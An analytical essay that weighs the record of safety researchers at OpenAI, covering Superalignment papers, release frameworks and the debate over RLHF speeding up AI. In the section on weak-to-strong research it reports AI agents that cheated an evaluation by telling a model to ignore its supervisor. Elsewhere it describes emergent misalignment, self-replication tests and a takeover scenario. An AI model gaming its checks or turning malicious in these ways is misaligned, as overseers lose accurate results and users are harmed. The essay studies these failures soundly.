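The evidence from 2024 comes from an unrepresentative group. Unhappy employees are more likely to resign than happy ones, and those with a specific grievance are more likely to talk to reporters. Until May 2024, the exit agreements had the opposite effect because they kept many critics silent. So the number of people who complained in public is a poor guide to how many were dissatisfied, and it could be wrong in either direction.

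Readers can also easily count the same witness several times. Kokotajlo spoke to Vox, the New York Times and Fortune, and he helped to organise the open letter. Some of Kahn's six anonymous sources in 2024 may have been among the four people who gave The New Yorker its 1–2% figure in 2026, so what look like ten separate confirmations could come from as few as six people. Several of those who left, including Leike, Schulman and Markov, later joined Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and presents itself as the more careful company. Joining it is consistent with their stated concerns, but it also gave them a reason to emphasise the contrast between the two companies.

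The opinions of those who stayed need the same care. According to Platformer, most employees seemed content in mid-2024. Nearly all of them had threatened to resign if Altman did not come back, but they also held shares that his return made more valuable, potentially by millions of dollars. At the trial, OpenAI's "chief futurist", who had stayed, was one of several witnesses who disputed the claim that the company had abandoned its safety commitments, as Miller (2026) reports in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*. He testified that Musk had once called him a "jackass" in a company meeting after a dispute about safety, which suggests that he was willing to raise the subject with powerful people. Kokotajlo would reply that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what most colleagues think and have an incentive to believe.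 That is true, but it also applies to groups of former employees.

The people who resigned in 2024 can also tell us little about what it was like to weigh an offer from a small nonprofit in 2017. Many safety-minded people who joined between 2016 and 2018 had left by the end of 2020, several of them to found Anthropic. Those who resigned in 2024 had mostly joined later, or had chosen to stay when Anthropic's founders left.

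### What people remember of their own reasons

Most people who left described their reasons for joining only in hindsight. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), former employees wrote that they had joined because they wanted to ensure the safety of the systems OpenAI was developing. They were probably sincere, but they wrote this after resigning, in a letter to politicians about a bill they supported. They didn't mention the ordinary attractions of the job, such as interesting problems, talented colleagues and high pay, which few people list when they explain a resignation on principle.

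People who left in protest may also distort the story unintentionally. It is easier to accept that the company changed than to admit having misjudged it, so some may remember the early years as better than they were. Others decide, as Markov did, that the promises were empty all along. Hindsight bias can also distort people's memories of their own predictions, so a former employee may sincerely recall doubts she did not have when she joined.

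Leike was impressed by the pledge when he posted about it in July 2023. He made his "retention tool" remark to The New Yorker nearly three years later, after the refusals, his resignation and a move to a competitor. Although the later remark is better evidence of what the promise did for OpenAI, the 2023 post more reliably shows what he believed when he agreed to lead the team.

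## Counting what the researchers achieved inside

During the Superalignment team's brief existence, its members wrote three papers that anyone can check and helped run a $10 million grants programme. Other safety researchers at OpenAI designed tests and release reviews, argued with colleagues about particular launches, and took their knowledge elsewhere when they left. Whether any of this work needed a frontier lab matters almost as much as its quality, because work that a university could have done is a weaker reason to join OpenAI.

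### Weak supervisors and strong models

The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), deals with a gap in RLHF. People can usefully rate a model's answers only while they can tell good ones from bad, and a future system might write a million lines of code that nobody can follow. Nobody can yet experiment on humans supervising superhuman AI, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superhuman system.

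They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. To find out the best the large model could do, they also trained a copy of it on correct labels. They then calculated how much of the gap the large model had closed:

performance gap recovered = (large model's score − small model's score) ÷ (best possible score − small model's score)

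If the small model scores 60%, the best possible score is 90%, and the large model scores 75%, the large model has recovered half the gap. A result of zero would mean the large model did no better than the small model that supervised it.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Gap recovered with the best extra technique |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | About half, for GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 | Nearly 80% |
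| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Higher, especially for large models |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Better, but still far from all of it |

On the language tasks, the extra technique rewarded the large model for its own confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. In chess, having each model supervise a slightly larger one helped.

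The bottom row is closest to how OpenAI trains ChatGPT, and it has the worst results. Burns and his co-authors concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work, and they described their techniques as proofs of concept that nobody should deploy yet. They also gave reasons the real problem could be harder than their version. GPT-4 had already been trained on a great deal of text by competent humans, so the knowledge they wanted to draw out was there. A future model might also be so good at predicting people that it learns to give the answer its supervisor would give instead of its own best answer.

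Later researchers have explained these limits and tried to overcome them. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that the main constraints are the quality of the weak model and the choice of training objective, and that too much training on weak labels does harm. Burns's team had already seen this harm in experiments, where a large model trained on labels from a much smaller one often began to get worse before finishing its first pass through the data.

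A follow-up came from Anthropic, where two of the original authors, Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, now work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the human authors had already spent seven days tuning earlier methods on two small, freely available models and had recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that the best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, and that some agents cheated. One agent found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it told the large model to pick that answer and ignore its supervisor. The researchers disqualified such entries. When they tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, performance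 improved by only half a point, which was too small to distinguish from noise.

A university group could have invented this set-up. Burns and his co-authors listed among its advantages that it works with any pair of models and doesn't require expensive ones, and Wen's team has since used a pair that would run on a single graphics card. But the two most sobering findings, the 10% on ChatGPT's preference data and the failure on Claude Sonnet 4, both required a company's private data or training systems. In this line of work, access to a frontier lab was most useful for finding out that a promising method did not yet work on the data and models behind real products.

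The Superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, and work on that idea has also continued after the team ended. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that reduced ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. People already know how to recognise and measure these faults, so the harder problem of judging work that humans cannot evaluate is still open. But the plan looks much less far-fetched than it did in July 2023.

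### Looking inside GPT-4

The team's second paper, on interpretability, appeared in June 2024, a month after OpenAI closed the team. A language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, each of which helps represent many unrelated concepts, so researchers can learn little by reading the list directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds the list from a far larger set of units, called latents, only a few of which can be active at a time. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one concept that a person can recognise.

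In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues made this work on a much larger scale. Their version keeps the *k* most active latents and sets the others to zero, which gives direct control over how many are in use. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in a large autoencoder stop activating. The researchers cut this to 7% in an autoencoder with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4.

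The most informative result from Gao's team is less flattering. When they replaced part of GPT-4's internal state with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. The autoencoder therefore missed a good deal of what GPT-4 was doing. It scored 98.2% on a measure that earlier researchers had used, but to their credit, Gao's team put that figure in a footnote because they thought the measure was too easy.

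OpenAI's researchers kept using the tool after the Superalignment team had gone. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated other researchers' odd discovery that a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples can become malicious in general. For instance, after they trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, they asked it for quick ways to make money, and it suggested robbing a bank. The team compared the activity of 2.1 million latents before and after such training, tested 1,000 candidates by turning each one up, and found ten that strongly controlled the behaviour. One of them seemed to represent a toxic character. Turning it up made an ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down made the corrupted models behave better. In some cases the latent revealed the problem before tests of the model's answers did.

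That is about as close as any of the Superalignment research has come to a practical safety tool. Outsiders can now use it too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Bonn and the Lamarr Institute, found similar features in four models whose weights anyone can download.

Other groups have had disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, including some disguised in ways that were absent from the detector's training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied directly to the model's internal state, detected these requests almost perfectly, and detectors built from sparse autoencoders did worse. The team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in them.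 *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also reports that autoencoders did better on some individual datasets but had no consistent advantage over simpler methods.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raised a more basic doubt. They trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values, which should have ruined them, but these scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones. In another test, they built artificial data from 3,200 known features. Under fairly realistic conditions, three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features. The design Gao's team had used recovered 43%, so their choice of design holds up well, even though it still missed most of the features.

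Only researchers with access to GPT-4 could have done the 2024 study as it stands. The method did not require that access, since Gao's team also developed it on GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that is free to download. The team released the code and the GPT-2 autoencoders.

### A model that criticises code

The third paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, also June 2024), is about helping human raters notice mistakes. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described each one, and then rated several critiques of the code. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could tell which critiques had found them. The researchers then used these ratings to train CriticGPT by RLHF.

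CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones than it did. The team estimated that without CriticGPT's special training, OpenAI would have needed a model with roughly 30 times as much computing power to miss as few bugs.

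According to the paper's abstract, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving natural errors. OpenAI's announcement of the same research, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), instead gives 63% as how often they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's. Anyone quoting the number as a measure of progress in oversight should know which comparison they mean.

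OpenAI announced that it was starting to build such critics into the process people use to rate ChatGPT's answers. Eighteen months later, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but had not been suitable for practical deployment. Maja Trębacz worked on both projects. Their new reviewer can search a whole codebase and run the code, and it checks every change that OpenAI's engineers propose. When it comments, the engineers alter the code about 53% of the time. Trębacz and her colleagues credit it with preventing several critical failures, but they worry that people will rely on it too much.

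This is the clearest case of Superalignment research leading to something in daily use. It is also part of Codex, OpenAI's commercial coding product, so it counts both for and against the researchers' decision to join. The original study relied on OpenAI's contractors and data from its training process, which an outside group would have struggled to match.

### The grants

OpenAI launched the grants in December 2023, together with the weak-to-strong paper. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, the company offered academic labs, nonprofits and individuals between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no alignment experience. OpenAI wanted to bring new people into the field, and the topics included weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability and using AI to help people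 evaluate AI.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was a partner in the programme. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* said that at least half the money came from his philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures. If so, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million. The researchers themselves chose the topics, persuaded people to fund the work and selected the projects. None of this strictly requires a frontier lab, though OpenAI's name must have attracted applicants.

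The $10 million is a measure of effort. To judge what it achieved, an auditor would have to find out what the recipients published, whether they stayed in the field, and who else would have funded them. OpenAI has kept paying for outside research since the team closed. It gave £5.6 million to a £27 million alignment fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The fund has chosen 60 projects from more than 800 applications.

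### From papers to lower risk

Papers are easy to count, but a paper lowers the risk of a catastrophe only if the method works outside the experiment, a developer adopts it, and it then prevents harm that other precautions would have missed. McAleese and his co-authors wrote that the ideal test would compare models trained with and without the help of a critic. That was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models. They acknowledged that it might not, because the critics could introduce consistent errors of their own.

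By this standard, the three papers' methods have had different degrees of success. The weak-to-strong methods have worked very well on small models but have not yet improved a commercial one. Sparse autoencoders have helped to diagnose one kind of failure, but for some other jobs a tool that takes less compute works better. The code critic's successor is used daily, mostly to find ordinary bugs. These limits don't count against the research, since learning that a method fails can save others years of effort. But a defender of the recruits should claim credit for useful knowledge and a few tools, which is a smaller achievement than a measured fall in risk.

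Credit for papers is also hard to divide. The autoencoder paper has nine authors and lists Leo Gao as the primary contributor. Dividing credit for it equally across the Superalignment team would overstate what a typical member achieved. Suppose a team of 25 produces work worth 100 units and one member accounts for 60. The average is 4 units per person, but the other 24 people contributed about 1.7 each. An applicant who did not expect to be the exceptional one should have expected to contribute the lower amount.

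The same caution applies to the team's leaders, because some of what the group achieved before the board crisis may have depended on Sutskever's standing in the company.

### Tests and reviews before release

Safety staff also changed how OpenAI prepared its models for release. These changes directly affected products, so they could have prevented harm sooner than any paper, but outsiders can check them only through company documents, leaks and testimony.

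Testing for dangerous abilities became a regular part of OpenAI's release process with GPT-4. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and invited outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour before releasing it in March 2023. One group, from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. Barnes led that group, which later became METR. So two former employees designed one of the best-known safety tests of an OpenAI model from outside the company, although they needed OpenAI's cooperation to run it before the release.

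In December 2023 OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules linking a model's measured abilities to what the company may do with it. The original version covered four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and models acting autonomously. Staff rated a model's risk for each danger as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if every rating was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and could develop it further only if none was critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, management decided, and the board could overrule management.

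This looks a lot like the plan that Kokotajlo said people at OpenAI had in 2022. The last step of that plan, turning voluntary commitments into law, partly happened in 2025, when California passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks of this kind. OpenAI's safety staff can claim only part of the credit, because METR had been promoting such policies and Anthropic published its own in September 2023, three months before OpenAI did.

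OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025. The table shows what has become of the main practices.

| Practice | What happened to it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rules tying release to measured abilities | OpenAI kept them in 2025, with two levels instead of four | Kept |
| Safety Advisory Group | Still reviews models and advises management | Kept |
| Review by the Deployment Safety Board | Microsoft released a model in India before the review, and Murati testified that Altman misled her about whether another model needed one | Weakened in practice |
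| Fixed safeguards whatever competitors do | OpenAI may now relax them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection | Weakened |
| Persuasion as a tracked danger | OpenAI moved it out of the framework and into its general usage rules | Dropped from the framework |
| AGI Readiness team's research | OpenAI closed the team in 2024 | Mostly dropped |
| Power to halt a release from outside management | A committee of the nonprofit has had it in writing since 2025 | Strengthened |

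The clause about competitors is the most worrying change, because companies are most tempted to lower their standards when they face competition. Under OpenAI's own conditions for using the clause, the company would have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. The reduction from four levels to two matters less than it seems, because the two levels OpenAI removed had not triggered any special precautions.

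Only people inside a company can write its release rules and make colleagues follow them, so this was the work that researchers at OpenAI could least have done from a job elsewhere. But a company can easily change such rules after the people who wrote them leave.

### Arguments won and lost

A safety researcher might hope above all to change a dangerous decision while the company is making it. This seems to have happened in a few known cases. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 because staff feared that people would use it to produce disinformation and spam. OpenAI released larger and larger versions over the next nine months while watching for misuse, and found little. Critics thought the danger was exaggerated and the delay was a publicity stunt. With hindsight the model was harmless, but the staff had shown that they could get a launch postponed. Employees also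 stopped the "countries plan" by talking about quitting.

The known defeats are more recent and concern more powerful models. In 2019 Amodei failed to keep the merger veto out of Microsoft's deal. Safety staff did not stop the release in India. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that several of its former safety researchers supported. That July, the Washington Post reported that employees had felt pressured to finish GPT-4o's safety tests in about a week to meet a launch date the company had already set. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

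Safety staff may have had more influence when OpenAI was small, poor and dependent on a few researchers. Most of the cases fit this explanation, but they are a biased sample. If a researcher persuades a manager to delay a product or remove a feature, outsiders may never hear of it. She is bound by confidentiality, and her manager has little reason to disclose that the original plan was unsafe. Defeats are more likely to become public, because people resign over them and sometimes testify.

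Outsiders could greatly underestimate how often safety staff win arguments if they hear about a larger share of the defeats than of the victories. Suppose staff contested ten launches and won five times. If outsiders hear about 40% of the defeats and 10% of the victories, they would hear of an average of two defeats and 0.5 victories. Staff would then seem to have won one argument in five, when they won half.

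Still, a defender cannot simply assume enough secret successes to support the argument. Some failures also take years to come out, as the release in India did. A claim of hidden influence deserves more weight when it includes details such as which decision changed, who changed it and what the company would otherwise have released. Someone who has only a general impression of being listened to may be right, but people who stay in a job have an obvious reason to believe they have influence.

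### What people took with them

Some of the most visible results of the researchers' years inside OpenAI came after they had left. The largest is Anthropic, which later hired Leike, Schulman, Kirchner and Markov. People disagree about whether a second frontier lab made the world safer, and the answer depends on how competition affects both labs. Anthropic did give safety researchers another employer with powerful models, and Leike's work on weak supervision shows that a research programme can continue after a move between companies.

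Others went to organisations that do not train frontier models. METR has become one of the main independent testers of AI systems. It is known especially for measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which Hilton joined, does theoretical work. Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024 and later returned to OpenAI as a director. Brundage founded an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence, which has published very little that outsiders could assess.

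Barnes and Christiano learned at OpenAI how a lab trains and releases its models, and they met the people whose cooperation they later needed. But both were able researchers who would probably have done useful work anyway, so joining OpenAI should get credit only for what the job added to their knowledge, reputation and contacts. That credit is smaller for people who were already well known.

The withdrawal of the exit agreements is easier to attribute. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign and Piper's reporting led OpenAI to abandon its threat to former employees' equity within days. Only someone who had worked there could have refused, so in that sense the result needed an insider. But he was helping to undo a harm OpenAI had caused, and it would be odd to count that as a reason for joining.

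A few weeks later, thirteen people signed the open letter on the right to warn. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to support open criticism and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. Hardly any of this was binding at the time. California's 2025 law protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. The letter had made the problem familiar to legislators, but the law passed mostly because of politicians and campaign groups, and nobody can say with confidence that it would have failed without the letter.

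Kokotajlo then founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon outpace the people trying to control them. It has two endings, one of which is catastrophic for humanity. The scenario reached an audience that few safety papers reach, including the US vice-president, JD Vance, who said he had read it. Its central events are set in 2027, so the forecast can't be fully checked yet, and its wide readership is not evidence that policy has become safer.

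His years at OpenAI clearly made readers take him more seriously, because newspapers introduced him as the former employee who had been ready to give up most of his family's wealth to speak freely. But he was already a skilled forecaster when he joined. In 2021, the year before, he had used only public information to write a set of predictions about AI up to 2026 that turned out to be unusually accurate.

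## Estimating the harm done and what would have happened anyway

Critics say the safety researchers also did harm at OpenAI. Their technical work, above all RLHF, made AI more useful and profitable, which may have sped up the development of dangerous systems. Their presence also made the company look responsible, which may have helped it recruit and avoid scrutiny. How much a particular researcher is to blame for this depends on what would have happened if she had turned the job down.

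### Replaceability

Suppose a researcher does 10 units of good and 4 units of harm in her job, and the runner-up would have done 7 units of good and 3 of harm. Her counterfactual impact is then 3 units of good and 1 of harm. Replaceability reduces both, so a defender who excuses the harm by saying that someone else would have done it also has to give up most of the credit for the good.

Subtracting what would have happened anyway may not reduce the harm and the good a researcher did by the same proportion. A company with customers will always pay somebody to make its product more useful, but it may not pay anybody to study problems that its present products don't have. If she had turned the job down, the person hired instead might have done nearly all of the harm and much less of the good. That is a respectable argument for joining, but only if her concern about safety changed what she worked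 on.

The argument that someone else would have done the same work is weaker for rare specialists. A lab that loses one of 200 good applicants for an engineering job can hire another who is nearly as good. In 2017, very few people had advanced training in machine learning and had also spent years thinking about alignment. Paul Christiano had just finished a doctorate in learning theory, and he later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to an interview by Filan (2021). If he had declined the job, OpenAI might have left it empty or hired someone with quite different aims. More of the effect of his work there, good and bad, is therefore attributable to him.

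### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for a high score. Scoring a video game is simple, but it is much harder to write a formula for how well a robot has cleaned a table, and a system may find a way to get a high score without doing what its designers wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, connected this problem to wider fears about misaligned AI and addressed it by learning the score from people's preferences.

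The system first tries out some behaviour, and a person watches two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give each clip a score that predicts such choices:

probability that a person prefers A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to match the predictions to people's choices as closely as possible. Meanwhile the original system practises whatever earns a high predicted score, and this practice produces new clips for people to compare.

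The reward model saves a lot of human effort because it can score millions of actions that nobody has watched. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. Simulated robots learned from 700 comparisons, which took people less than an hour at three to five seconds each.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, described how RLHF came to be used on language models. An early attempt in mid-2017 did not look promising. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI at about that time, started a larger team in 2018 that completed its first language project in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and improved the results until they seemed ready for real products. Ryan Lowe ultimately led the work to put them into products, and Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

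The product was InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). GPT-3 could continue text but often didn't follow users' instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to users' requests and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings, then trained the imitating model further to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

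The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the model should have relied on a supplied text, the large InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but much more toxic when asked to be toxic. RLHF had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

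The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that RLHF did more to make a model helpful than making it 100 times larger. They welcomed this because companies are more likely to adopt an alignment method that costs little. A critic could cite the same finding as proof that an alignment team had given OpenAI a commercial breakthrough.

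Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that a model without InstructGPT's special training would have needed more than 3,900 times as much computing power to match it at following instructions. On some other language tests the figure was over 130, and on many there was no gain. They had little confidence in any single estimate, and the InstructGPT one combines the effects of imitation and RLHF. The pattern suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities easier to use, which is less alarming than creating new ones but can be worth as much money.

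OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way as InstructGPT and released it eight months after the InstructGPT paper. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (Sun, 2023) attributed ChatGPT and GPT-4's skill at following instructions largely to RLHF.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano published his defence in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. He had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people, perhaps with AI assistants, judge what a system does and to train it on those judgements. He expected problems with simple versions, because people can't always evaluate consequences and a system might behave well only until it was strong enough to do serious damage. He wanted to work on remedies, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. But before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought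 human judgements were too expensive to train on at all, so they weren't interested in problems that would arise later. He built the basic version to overcome that objection.

Christiano also responded to the claim that RLHF had sped up dangerous AI. He thought it contributed little to revenue at that point, because imitation worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it as it became more valuable. He argued that holding it back would have led the world to underestimate AI for longer, so progress would have come later but more abruptly. He added that safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution to its progress should usually be small.

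In a footnote he added later, he guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI, though not the top ten. He estimated that this work sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over the period, or perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. But they cover only his own contribution, and the dispute that followed was about ChatGPT as a whole.

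### Would imitation have been enough?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that the claim about revenue baffled him. ChatGPT had just become a sensation, and he thought RLHF was about the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had spread because it was an easy-to-use chat window that showed people how far AI had already come, and that it would have done about as well if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations.

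OpenAI's own results count against that last claim. About 73% of the time, contractors preferred the full InstructGPT to a version that had only learned to imitate. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that many on Meta's team also preferred imitation at first, but that reinforcement learning turned out to be highly effective for its cost. People can recognise a good answer that they could not have written, so a model that learns from their comparisons can come to write better answers than they do.

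Two months earlier, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), most of them also at Meta, had come to nearly the opposite conclusion in *LIMA*. They trained a model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without any reinforcement learning. In 65% of cases, people rated its answers as equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. But it responded safely to only 80% of 30 sensitive requests, and to only six of the ten that had a malicious purpose. The training data included just 13 examples about safety, so adding more might have prevented some of these failures.

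That weakness matters commercially, because a company can't easily sell a chatbot that abuses its customers. Habryka's example was Sydney, the Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted users in February 2023. One commentator had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka thought the result showed how poorly the next-best method worked. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had just done the training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models trained without RLHF did not. The example is weak evidence because it depends on a guess about Microsoft's methods.

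Training by imitation alone would probably have produced a popular chatbot in 2022, though a somewhat worse one that embarrassed OpenAI more often. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which looks high given how much the better model and the free chat window contributed. But Christiano's claim that imitation would have worked "nearly as well" seems to understate how much RLHF mattered.

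### Who else would have built it?

Researchers had trained AI systems on human feedback before 2017. That year, Christiano and colleagues cited more than a dozen earlier studies and claimed mainly to have made the approach work with modern neural networks. By 2020 other groups had used human feedback as a reward in translation, dialogue and story writing. Somebody else would almost certainly have applied it to large language models.

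It is much harder to say when this would have happened otherwise. Habryka pointed out that when ChatGPT came out, the only other capabilities lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. DeepMind is a partial exception, since it had described an RLHF chatbot called Sparrow in September 2022, but Irving co-wrote the paper. Christiano thought John Schulman would have done this or something equally good, because he specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. Christiano believed Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have left RLHF alone if someone had persuaded him that it would remove a commercial obstacle.

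Nearly all these candidates had worked together at OpenAI, so they are weak evidence of how quickly an outsider would have made the same advance. The Llama 2 team is better evidence. Many of its members were reluctant to use reinforcement learning even after OpenAI had shown that it worked, which suggests that other companies could have taken much longer to adopt it without OpenAI's example.

Another commenter told Christiano that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, he had done no good, and if they would not have, he was responsible for everything it did for capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, as it does in most of science. This answer works only if he sped up the research by more than he sped up the products. Suppose, using invented dates, that without his team RLHF for language models would have arrived in 2021 instead of 2019, and a chatbot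 like ChatGPT in mid-2023 instead of late 2022. His team's work would then have given alignment researchers two extra years with the method and started the commercial race about half a year early. Christiano made roughly this argument when he said that his team did the work before it mattered commercially, and that others would have done it once it did.

He also conceded that the early start had been less useful than he had hoped. Debate and similar methods needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected, so researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked with smaller models. He thought critics had a better case against safety-minded people who helped train language models in the first place. That would apply most of all to Dario Amodei, whose teams built GPT-2 and GPT-3.

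### Ten billion dollars and two weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, largely by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano found this unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was defining investment broadly enough to think the whole industry would invest $200 billion to $500 billion in AI in 2023. An extra $10 billion was a rise of only 2–5%. Christiano said he was probably happy to agree with that, and guessed how much sooner it would make advanced AI arrive.

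| Whose estimate | What caused the speed-up | How much sooner advanced AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | A 2–5% rise in total investment | 1–2 weeks, or under a week if the rise lasts only one year |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT, all things considered | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT, all things considered | 8–16 weeks |

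Habryka reached the $10 billion figure through a chain of guesses. He supposed that investment varies by about half from year to year and that half of this variation depends on how well products do. That left $50–125 billion that depended on products, and ChatGPT would need to account for 8–20% of it. Christiano pointed out, in Habryka's favour, that such effects don't have to add up to a fixed total. If annual investment typically varies by $100 billion, then 100 independent events could each move it by $10 billion, because the squares of the effects add up (100 × 10² = 100²). On that reasoning, $10 billion is a large but not absurd effect for one product.

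The estimate of total investment is less certain. Another commenter calculated that $50 billion from each of four big technology companies would pay for about 55,000 people per company to work on AI, which seemed far too many for companies with 100,000 to 200,000 employees. If the true total was $100 billion, ChatGPT raised it by 10% rather than 2–5%.

Neither man set out how he turned money into time, but a simple model gives a rough check. Suppose investment multiplies by *g* every year, and that a popular product permanently raises it by a fraction *x*. Investment then reaches any given level earlier than it otherwise would:

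time gained in years = ln(1 + *x*) ÷ ln(*g*)

If investment doubles every year, a 2% rise equals about 10 days of growth and a 5% rise about 26 days. This range is a little higher than Christiano's one to two weeks, which is reasonable because he expected diminishing returns from extra money. A 10% rise would equal about seven weeks. Habryka's range is higher partly because he supposed that the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does, and so would speed it up three to five times as much.

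Companies now spend several times as much on AI as they did in 2023. If ChatGPT added a fixed $10 billion, that is now a very small part of the total and mattered even less than Christiano thought. But ChatGPT may have made investment grow faster, in which case the effect accumulates. Suppose investment would have doubled every year without ChatGPT and multiplied by 2.1 every year with it. It would reach 16 times its starting level after 3.74 years instead of 4, about 14 weeks sooner. A difference in growth too small to detect could produce a figure near the top of Habryka's range.

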